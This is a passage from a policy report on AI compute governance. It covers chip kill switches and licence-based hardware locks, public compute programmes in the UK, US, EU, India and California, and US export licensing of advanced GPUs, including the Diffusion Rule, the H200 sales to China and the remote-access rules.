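A kill switch lets someone other than the owner shut a chip off. On 31 July 2025, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and to claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them off remotely was already mature.

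Nvidia denied this, and a few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a broader case against kill switches. He argued that a built-in way to disable chips would help hackers and hostile states and damage trust in American technology. He also rejected the comparison with phones that can be located or erased remotely, because the phone's owner controls those functions. As a warning, he cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, since Chinese customers will not buy chips that they think the US government can turn off.

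Congressional drafts of the Chip Security Act would forbid the government to require kill switches, but manufacturers could still add them voluntarily. Whether the ban covers offline licensing would depend on its wording, because a regulator can shut off a chip by withholding its licence, without sending a command.

This difference weakens part of Nvidia's security argument. Petrie designed the security blocks to stop when permission runs out, since nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. A hacker who stole the signing keys could keep forbidden chips running but could not use the keys to shut down other people's chips. All the chips would eventually stop if every copy of the keys were destroyed, or if the chips were cut off from the authority that issues licences. Petrie proposes secure backups of the keys in several places, and licences that last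 long enough for owners to restore contact or deliver new ones by hand. These precautions make a mass shutdown unlikely, but a mass shutdown would be impossible if the chips needed no licence.

In reply, supporters of flexHEGs also propose dividing control among several states and publishing the design, so that no government could change the rules alone and outside experts could look for hidden functions. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute could be badly abused, but they point out that flexHEGs can also be set up only to verify claims, with no power to stop a chip. Publishing the design is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it is hard to check that a finished chip matches its design.

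Shared control suits an international agreement better than it suits export controls. China might accept a limit that applied equally to American chips and that the US could not change alone. BIS could hardly use shared control to keep chips from China, because the Chinese government would have a say in the rules. A lock for export controls would have to leave the decision with the US government and its allies. The Chinese regulator suspected this kind of lock in 2025.

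## Public compute programmes

Public compute programmes help people who lack chips, unlike hardware controls, which restrict people who already have them. The main programmes are the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), the EU's AI factories, the IndiaAI Mission and California's planned CalCompute.

### Who pays and who owns the machines

In the UK, the state buys the supercomputers for the AI Research Resource (AIRR) and universities run them. According to Salmon's *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (2026), the first stage cost £250 million and centred on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government has promised more than £1 billion to make the AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. The AIRR's official page, *AI Research Resource*, now lists Isambard-AI and Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine that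 opened to its first users in August 2026.

Two published descriptions imply that Zenith has 576 GPUs. Each server has eight AMD MI355X GPUs and two 64-core CPUs, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists a Cambridge machine of this type with 156,672 cores, counting the 256 compute units in each GPU as well as the CPU cores. One server therefore has 8 × 256 + 2 × 64 = 2,176 cores, which gives a total of 72 servers.

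The US programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), relies on computing time and other resources contributed by federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center and a centre in Texas will now coordinate these contributions. The NAIRR still has no permanent status in law, although a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill this year that would give it one.

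A second NSF programme follows the same model. The NSF will spend $100 million on up to ten state or regional hubs, in which universities, companies, charities and local governments pool money for computing. The NSF's share pays for coordination, training and teaching. Even if ten hubs split the $100 million equally and spent it all on chips, each would have $10 million, enough for about 330 H100s at $30,000 apiece. Pooling lets federal money support more computing, but the partners decide how much computing power there is to share.

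EuroHPC, a joint European body, buys supercomputers with money from the EU and its member states. By October 2025 it had selected 19 AI factories, which offer startups and researchers access to a supercomputer and technical help. The planned gigafactories would be much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The EU wants private investors to provide most of the money, so the gigafactories would also have to earn a return.

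The Indian government pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill for GPUs that private data-centre companies offer through the IndiaAI Mission, so it does not need to own any chips. The mission's budget of about $1.2 billion over five years also covers data, training and startups.

CalCompute, California's planned public cluster, is the least advanced of these programmes. The state's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, set up a consortium to design the cluster, preferably based at the University of California. The consortium must deliver its plan by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would still have to fund the machines.

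The chip counts for India and the EU factories below date from 2025.

| Programme | Who provides the machines | AI chips | Price to users | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | Federal agencies, universities and companies | No fixed total | Free to approved projects | Pilot running; operations centre announced September 2026 |
| AIRR (UK) | The state, through universities | Isambard-AI 5,448; Dawn 1,024; Zenith 576 (calculated) | Free, but companies must fund part of the project | Running; twentyfold expansion planned by 2030 |
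| AI factories (EU) | EU and member states | About 24,000 in JUPITER, the largest machine | Free for most research and for startups' innovation projects | 19 selected |
| AI gigafactories (EU) | Mostly private investors, with public support | About 100,000 each | Not set | Planned |
| IndiaAI Mission | Private companies | More than 38,000 | About 65 rupees (less than $1) per GPU hour | Running |
| CalCompute (California) | The state, if the legislature funds it | None yet | Not set | Plan due by 1 January 2027 |

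### How users get time

Most programmes measure awards in GPU hours, meaning one GPU for one hour. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the British state's main research funder, awards time on Isambard-AI through several routes. Newcomers can ask for up to 10,000 hours through the Gateway route, and small companies for up to 20,000 through Rapid Access, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The largest route, AI Open Access, awards between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours for six or twelve months.

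The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's announcement *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) values 160,000 hours at just over £500,000, or about £3.10 an hour. At that rate, the largest award would be worth about £4.4 million.

The 2026 round of AI Open Access had eight million hours to give away, equal to 61 days of the whole machine. Under the rules in *AI open access call* (2026), the applicants judge one another:

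1. UKRI checks that each proposal is eligible.
2. Each applicant reviews up to five other proposals. UKRI rejects the proposal of anyone who misses the deadline.
3. The reviews place each proposal in one of three tiers. The top tier receives hours first, and the middle tier shares what is left.
4. Where there are too few hours for a tier, a partial lottery decides who gets them.

UKRI assigns the reviews so that applicants cannot improve their own ranking by marking down a rival. Because of the lottery, reviewers do not have to draw fine distinctions between proposals that are about equally good. UKRI and the business department, BIST, still make the final decision.

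One of the four criteria favours people who already have access to compute. Applicants have to show that they have used GPUs before and that their research cannot progress without more of them. A researcher without that experience can first try to get it through the Gateway route.

Companies receive the hours free but must also spend their own money. For a small company doing industrial research, the hours can account for at most 70 per cent of the project's eligible costs. A company that received 500,000 hours, worth about £1.6 million, would have to contribute at least £670,000. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the limit is 45 per cent and the same company would have to contribute at least £1.9 million. Subsidy law sets these limits, which keep out companies that have an idea but no money to staff it.

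Startups can apply instead to Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund. Through its *Offer Beyond Investment*, the fund offers up to a million GPU hours to companies it considers strategically important. It judges them on relevance to British capability, growth prospects, technical quality and need for compute. The government may also get something in return. Cosine, a London startup, received 500,000 hours to train a coding model. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the fund obtained an option to invest in Cosine's next funding round.

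The EU's AI factories award compute in similar tiers. Beginners can get up to 5,000 GPU hours, more experienced companies up to 50,000, and large projects more than that after a full review. In the US, researchers and teachers submit proposals to the NSF and its partners. Users in India apply for a subsidy and pay the rest of the bill, so they need some money even for a small experiment.

Access to a public machine is less assured than access to one's own. The British government reserves the right to pause any project's access to the AI Research Resource (AIRR) for "urgent national requirements", and promises only to give as much notice as possible.

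### What users have done with it

According to Salmon, 43 British universities ran 414 projects on the AIRR during the period that the consultancy London Economics evaluated for the government. About two-fifths of the users surveyed said that access had led to new products, services or innovations. These users had little reason to criticise a machine they used for free, and the survey could not show how many would have found compute elsewhere. A companion study estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public money spent on AI compute, but much of that return is still to come.

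In the US, the NAIRR pilot has supported more than 800 projects. Most work on public compute is science that uses AI. Researchers have used Dawn, for example, to work on personalised cancer vaccines and to model environmental change.

Some projects have trained language models. Tilde, a Latvian company, won two million GPU hours on LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland, and in 2025 released a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages. India has concentrated more of its support on a few developers. It gave the startup Sarvam AI 4,096 H100s for six months, and in February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. The largest award on Isambard-AI amounts to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirteenth as much.

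Evidence on unmet demand is weaker than the programmes' announcements suggest. London Economics found that the AIRR had enough capacity during the period it studied, but that demand was starting to put pressure on it. That pressure came largely from startups. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for over 67 million GPU hours. Isambard-AI can supply at most 47.7 million hours a year (5,448 chips × 8,760 hours), so the startups had requested about 17 months of the machine's full capacity. The fund doubled their share in response. However, because the hours are free, applicants have an incentive to request more than they need.

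A forecast for the whole country is harder to believe. Salmon reports that Technopolis, another consultancy, puts British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year and expects 1.1 trillion by 2031. The current figure would require about four million H100s running continuously. Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet 15 per cent of the demand for advanced compute. That would be at least five billion hours, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply, so the two estimates cannot both describe chip-hours. The 15 per cent may be a share of survey responses, in which users of national machines were probably overrepresented.

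### Apertus, a model from a public machine

Apertus is a clear example of a large language model built entirely with public compute. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in Lugano, which operates the Alps supercomputer. Alps has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 units, each combining a CPU with an H100-generation GPU.

The universities started the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023 and secured more than ten million GPU hours on Alps for it, a large block for a national project. A team that had to win that time in pieces, through competitions like the British ones, could not have planned a single long training run.

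They trained two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens from more than 1,000 languages. About 40 per cent of the text was in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, which commercial developers have little reason to serve. The team left out websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect their text, including older copies of those sites. It also changed the training method to make the models less likely to repeat long passages word for word.

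The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the training compute of the larger version:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a little under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation it would take 4.4 million chip-hours, or about 45 days on 4,096 chips, the most the team used. Breakdowns and lower utilisation would make the real run longer. At the British government's valuation, 4.4 million chip-hours would be worth about £14 million, excluding failed experiments, smaller test runs and salaries.

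In September 2025 the team published the model's parameters, the training code, the methods for rebuilding the data set and saved versions from different stages of training, far more than comes with most open-weight models. Outside researchers can therefore study how an ability or a fault developed during training, and check what the developers say about their data.

Apertus performed well compared with other models whose developers had published everything, especially in less common languages, but it was well behind the best commercial models of the time. The public machine provided computing power only for training. The telecommunications company Swisscom and Public AI, a nonprofit that relied on donated computing time, supplied the computers that ran the model for users.

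### The gap to the frontier

Public machines are much further from the largest commercial training runs than their rank among supercomputers suggests. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Isambard-AI has the same type of chip as Alps, so each of its 5,448 GPUs should deliver about as much as an H100, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second:

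5,448 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (2.2 × 10¹⁸) = 2.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about seven years

Nobody else could use the machine during those seven years. The least certain input is Grok 4's training compute, which Epoch AI had to infer from what xAI disclosed about its methods and hardware. If the true figure were half that estimate, the run would still take more than three and a half years. Frontier training runs have also grown since then. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the rate that Heim and Koessler estimated, the largest run a year after Grok 4 would occupy Isambard-AI for 29 years.

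The planned expansion would help a great deal, though less than the official target suggests. The government wants 420 exaflops by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Dawn supercomputer gets sixfold boost thanks to £36m funding injection*. That is twenty times Isambard-AI's 21 exaflops, and a system that powerful would need about four and a half months to train Grok 4, which is a realistic length for a training run. An exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so the target taken at face value would imply only 14 days. However, both exaflop figures count the chips' peak speed in very low-precision arithmetic, which for Isambard-AI is about ten times the useful speed in the calculation above. By 2030, the largest commercial runs would also be about 1,000 times larger than Grok 4 if they grew fourfold each year for five years.

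Public machines also age quickly. Salmon notes that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world ranking in one year, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th. A programme that buys one large machine and then waits several years before buying another falls further behind for most of that time.

Few users could get the whole machine. The largest award on Isambard-AI is about 1/250 of the compute used to train Grok 4. That award would be enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on nearly five trillion tokens, a third of the text used to train Apertus.

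Ellen Zegura, who heads the NSF's computing directorate, said the agency would be "priced out" of the very highest level of computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wants many researchers to have access one level below, where newer ideas get a chance, but said they have to stay "in shooting distance" of the top or there is no path from testing an idea to using it on a large scale. This is a sensible aim for research on methods, which can often start on small models, but it helps less with studying abilities that appear only in the largest ones.

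### Safety conditions and safety research

Applicants for AI Open Access have to explain the ethical questions their project raises and how they will deal with them, which is one of the four scored criteria. The rules do not require developers to test finished models for dangerous abilities or to get UKRI's approval before publishing the parameters. Sovereign AI carries out due diligence on companies and expects them to obey the law, including copyright law, but safety is not among its four criteria.

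Such light conditions are reasonable for most projects, since an award of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is only a fifth of the EU's threshold. They would be less reasonable for a run the size of Sarvam's allocation, or for a startup that uses its hours to adapt a powerful open-weight model, which takes far less compute than training one. A public operator could set stricter conditions, since it has the same usage records as a commercial cloud company and can also withdraw access. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British institute that studies data and AI, recommends that governments explore conditions on access, although the purpose of these conditions would be to keep the benefits of public compute from flowing to private companies.

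Several programmes support safety research, but few guarantee it a set number of compute hours. The first call for NAIRR projects in 2024 prioritised safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Under California's law, CalCompute should support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The IndiaAI Mission funds work on safe and trusted AI from a separate part of its budget. In the UK, AI Open Access prioritises fields such as medicine, materials and fusion, while Sovereign AI includes "trust & assurance" among its focus areas.

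The UK's strongest commitment is to its own AI Security Institute, which was promised priority access to the AIRR when the government founded it in 2023. This helps government researchers more than outside ones, who still compete with everyone else for hours. When the institute set up a fund for outside alignment research in 2025, it offered the researchers cloud credits from Amazon.

### Universal basic compute

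Unlike these programmes, which all select their users, universal basic compute would give every person a share of computing power as a right. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested it in a podcast interview in May 2024 as a possible alternative to universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Each person would receive a share of the compute for a future model, which he called GPT-7, and could use, sell or donate it, for instance to cancer research. In 2025 he described a version in which society would divide part of the world's AI output, measured in tokens, equally among all people.

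An entitlement shared equally among a population would give each person far less compute than an award gives its recipient. Isambard-AI's 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, divided among the UK's roughly 69 million people, come to about 41 minutes each. Running a model takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so with a model the size of Apertus, 41 minutes would produce about seven million tokens, or 19,000 a day for a year. This estimate assumes that chips work as efficiently as they do in training. They are usually less efficient when answering users' questions, so the real number would be lower. Each share would be useful for getting help with writing or programming but useless for training a model. One award of 1.4 million GPU-hours would use up the shares of about two million people.

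People don't have to convince a committee to receive an entitlement. Merit reviewers may reject an unusual idea, and people without a university or company behind them seldom apply. However, a merit award can give a single project enough compute for serious research. To match that by pooling entitlements, two million people would have to agree on a project.

If people could sell their shares of universal basic compute, companies that need compute would offer to buy them, and people short of money would be the first to accept. The programme would then work much like a basic income whose value changed with the price of computing, and the compute would go back to the highest bidders. Banning sales would prevent this but leave many shares unused.

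A share of raw computing time would let people run any open-weight model, whereas a share of GPT-7 would let them use only one company's product. That company would still decide what the model refuses to do, when to replace it and who loses access for breaking the rules. Altman's version would therefore spread the use of advanced AI widely without changing who controls its development.

### Does the money go back to the largest companies?

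Public compute is meant to reduce dependence on a few companies, but governments buy most of it from those companies. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, and the research organisation Data & Society made this objection to the plans for the NAIRR in 2021. They argued that by renting computing time from the large cloud companies, the government would pay the companies whose power it wanted to limit and get researchers used to their tools. The Ada Lovelace Institute likewise lists "simply subsidising incumbent companies" among the risks of public compute. It adds that some approaches ignore chip design and manufacture, and so do not reduce the underlying dependence.

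The evidence supports much of this. Isambard-AI, Alps and JUPITER all run on Nvidia chips. Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE are official partners in the AIRR. The NAIRR's private partners provide its users with resources, which may also win the partners future customers. In India, the subsidy goes to the companies that own the data centres, and much of their GPU spending goes to Nvidia.

Defenders of public compute can answer that a government that rents cloud time keeps no hardware when the money runs out, while one that buys a machine pays Nvidia once and then decides for several years who may use it and on what terms. The Swiss universities were able to give Apertus a long block of computing time and publish the result because no company had a say. This answers the objection about dependence on cloud companies fairly well, but it does not remove the dependence on chipmakers, since the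 owner will need new chips within a few years.

Governments can also buy from several suppliers. The British government said AMD's chips would make the country's computing more resilient when it announced the Cambridge upgrade (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). AMD competes with Nvidia, and software written for one company's chips can often run on the other's with few changes. But AMD is also a very large American company and relies on TSMC to make its chips, so buying from it does not reduce the concentration of manufacturing.

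A more ambitious answer is to use public orders to create new suppliers. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes the UK's plan for a £750 million supercomputer in 2030 with several kinds of chip. The budget includes £400 million for specialised chips. Of this, £150 million is an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that meets agreed requirements once somebody has developed it. A young company can use such a promise to raise money from investors. The commitment is for inference chips. That market is easier to enter than the market for training chips, where Nvidia has a larger advantage from its fast links between chips and its established software.

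The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a similar use of procurement as part of a wider industrial strategy. It also wants governments to protect decisions about public compute from industry lobbying, which is difficult when the suppliers are also official partners. The risk of industry influence is greatest where a programme has no machines of its own, as with the NAIRR, because a partner that dislikes a condition can stop contributing.

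## State decisions on which firms and countries get chips

Export licensing lets the US government decide who may buy chips with their own money, whereas a public compute programme can allocate only the chips its government has paid for. Nvidia and AMD are American companies, and US law also covers the chips that TSMC makes for them in Taiwan, because production there depends on US technology. A data centre in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi may therefore need a US licence to receive them.

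### How an export licence allocates compute

The seller applies to BIS for a licence, other government departments review the application, and BIS approves or refuses it. The outcome depends largely on the standard of review. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. In a case-by-case review, BIS starts with no presumption either way.

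US licensing rules for advanced GPUs depend on both the destination and the buyer's nationality. Before November 2026, sellers needed a licence to send these chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Since November 2023, they have also needed one to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever its data centre is. Twenty-two countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that later rule changes had left some doubt about this requirement until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed it in May 2026. BIS (2026) added that its guidance did not require legitimate data centres to stop using chips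 they already had.

The US has tried several ways of deciding who gets a licence:

| Arrangement | Main criterion | What the seller or recipient promises | How BIS checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | The country and the amount of compute | Security standards, for companies that want more than the quota allows | Certification and reports | Never enforced; rescinded |
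| H200 licences for China, January 2026 | The chip's performance and US supply | Screening of remote users | Laboratory tests and sellers' certifications | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Special status for the UAE, July 2026 | The individual recipient | Protection of US technology | Approval by name | In force |
| Overseas data centres, November 2026 | Where the data centre's customers have their headquarters | Disclosure of customers | Sellers' checks on data centres | In force |

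### Country quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in its last week in office. BIS reasoned that every export of advanced chips carries some risk of theft or diversion, even to an ally, but that foreign companies need large numbers of chips for other countries to benefit from AI. It therefore required a licence for every destination and made exceptions for buyers it trusted. The rule also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models, which a thief could copy without any chips.

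Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the resulting system to Allied rationing in the First World War. The US and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and the UK, could buy chips almost freely, while China and other embargoed countries could buy none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), each received a national quota.

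BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

Each country in the middle group could import up to 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. At the 40 per cent utilisation in the earlier example, these chips could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 58 days, but only if every buyer in the country put its chips into the same cluster. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), each buyer could order up to 26.9 million TPP per year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

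Companies could get more chips by accepting security conditions. A certified company from a middle-group country could get over six times its country's entire quota, while uncertified buyers shared that quota on a first-come, first-served basis. Large cloud companies from the US and allied countries could apply for a worldwide authorisation. Those with the authorisation had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the US and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. A company with 100,000 controlled chips could therefore place up to 7,000 in India.

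The chip industry opposed the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) objected that the quotas covered a vast range of ordinary computing products, regardless of how buyers used them or how large their clusters were. This objection is strong if the concern is training, since 50,000 chips spread among 500 companies cannot train a leading model, but weaker if the concern is smuggling, because a smuggler can collect chips from many small buyers.

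In May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and allied governments before the announcement, and uncertainty afterwards about which parts still applied. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule 18 months later.

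### H200 chips for China

The next large change loosened the controls on China. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The change applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100 and qualifies easily, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify.

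The seller must certify that exports will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American customers need. For each product, such as Nvidia's H200, it can ship to China and Macau at most half as many units as it has shipped to US customers, so the limit rises when US companies buy more.

BIS checks the chips more thoroughly than it checks their use. A laboratory in the US with no financial interest in the sale tests a sample that it chooses itself to confirm the chips' performance. But once the chips are in China, BIS relies mainly on the buyer to screen out prohibited remote users, such as military organisations. None of the conditions limits the size of the models an approved company may train.

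Oddly, under the rule a Chinese company could get a case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia.

The US government approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The chips had to pass through the US on their way from Taiwan, which let the US government collect a 25 per cent tariff. The Chinese government then restricted imports. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

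Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, which is roughly consistent with ten buyers getting up to 10,000 each. At that price, the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion, so Nvidia had presumably not recorded most of them as sales in that quarter. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion also includes other chips of the same generation.

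On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, without giving a reason. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise said that China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Sales of these chips to China therefore need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments.

### Gulf agreements and promises of investment

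The US has bargained with the Gulf states over investment as well as security. When Trump visited the UAE in May 2025, the two governments announced a plan for a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said that in return the UAE would build or finance data centres in the US at least as large and powerful as its own. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so each company could receive more computing power than the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for its whole country.

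In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the move by the country's status as a "Major Defense Partner" and its support for US security interests, including a US military operation. The licence exceptions for AI hardware apply only to recipients that BIS has approved by name, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026), which corrects some news reports that the UAE could now buy this hardware without a licence. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) likewise describes a separate approval process for AI chips.

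Approving companies by name gives BIS more control than a national quota, because BIS can reject one suspicious company without restricting every other buyer in the country. It also gives officials a lot of discretion, so a company in Abu Dhabi with excellent security may still lose access if relations between the US and the UAE deteriorate.

According to news reports in March 2026, US officials had drafted a rule that would have extended this kind of bargain to other countries. Very large orders would have required investment in the US or security guarantees. In November, BIS issued a rule that relies on licences and customer checks instead. An investment condition would have favoured rich buyers, and investment in American data centres would not stop a foreign data centre from renting its chips to a prohibited customer.

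### Overseas data centres with Chinese customers

Controls on shipments do not stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad. Dylan Patel of the research company SemiAnalysis said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* in January 2025 that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress estimates rented access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. ChinaTalk's estimate is higher, at two-fifths, so the share is uncertain.

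BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, extends the controls to rented compute. A seller needs a licence if it knows chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP. BIS reviews applications case by case.

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, these chips would take about 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than 50 years to train Grok 4. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the limit notably low, at less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a single buyer import each year without a licence. It will therefore affect many companies that rent chips only to run models for their users.

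BIS tried to close ways around the limit. It adds up the compute at separate data centres that share work as one system. A data centre also needs a licence if it takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, even if its operator had no part in importing them. Holland & Knight note that the rule also covers indirect access, such as when a Singaporean customer trains a model for a Chinese company. A data centre that already served Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

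Sellers do much of the checking and must find out who owns and controls a data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use. This gives Nvidia and server manufacturers a strong reason to ask, but they still depend on what the data centre tells them. A Chinese developer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres. It could not easily train one model on all 7,000, but it could use them to serve customers.

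The rule exempts compute that a company uses only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. ByteDance could rent chips to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to generate new videos. The seller must report the arrangement to BIS. The same chips can do both jobs, so BIS would need the usage records or workload classifiers described earlier to check the report.

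Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. This gives Amazon or Microsoft an advantage over a Malaysian cloud company that wants the same chips. The limit on Chinese customers still applies to American operators.

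The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It then asked Congress for new powers over remote access, but Congress has not granted them. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. The government was also divided. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it.

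### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control access to chips through cloud computing, an authority it had asked for. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*) by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, 2026, *BIS Export Policy Shift*). The bill will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

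The AI Overwatch Act has a much better chance of passing. It would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress more oversight of chip exports. Trump has opposed Blackwell sales to China, but under current law he or BIS could allow them without asking Congress. The bill also includes provisions on overseas data centres, some of which the White House added in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Those provisions could remove some doubt about the November rule.

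Eastland reports that it and the Chip Security Act are due to go into the defence bill that was still before Congress in early December 2026. The Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and press allied countries to do the same, is also due to be included.

The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies a legal right to buy advanced chips before manufacturers could sell them to China. Nvidia and the White House had it removed from the defence bill in 2025, and its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, now backs the AI Overwatch Act instead. The January 2026 rule is a weaker version of the same idea. It requires sellers to certify that H200 exports will not delay American orders, but sellers judge this themselves.

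### How China allocates compute

China's government mostly tries to direct demand towards domestic chips. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding could use only domestic chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones. Several provinces also subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips, which offsets some of the cost of the extra power these chips need.

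Chinese local governments help smaller companies with compute vouchers, which pay part of the cost of renting chips from approved providers. Shanghai announced vouchers worth 600 million yuan (about £62 million) in July 2025. At the British government's valuation of £3.10 per GPU hour, that would pay for about 20 million GPU hours, less than half of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Vouchers work much like India's subsidy, but a city can also use them to send customers to data centres with domestic chips.

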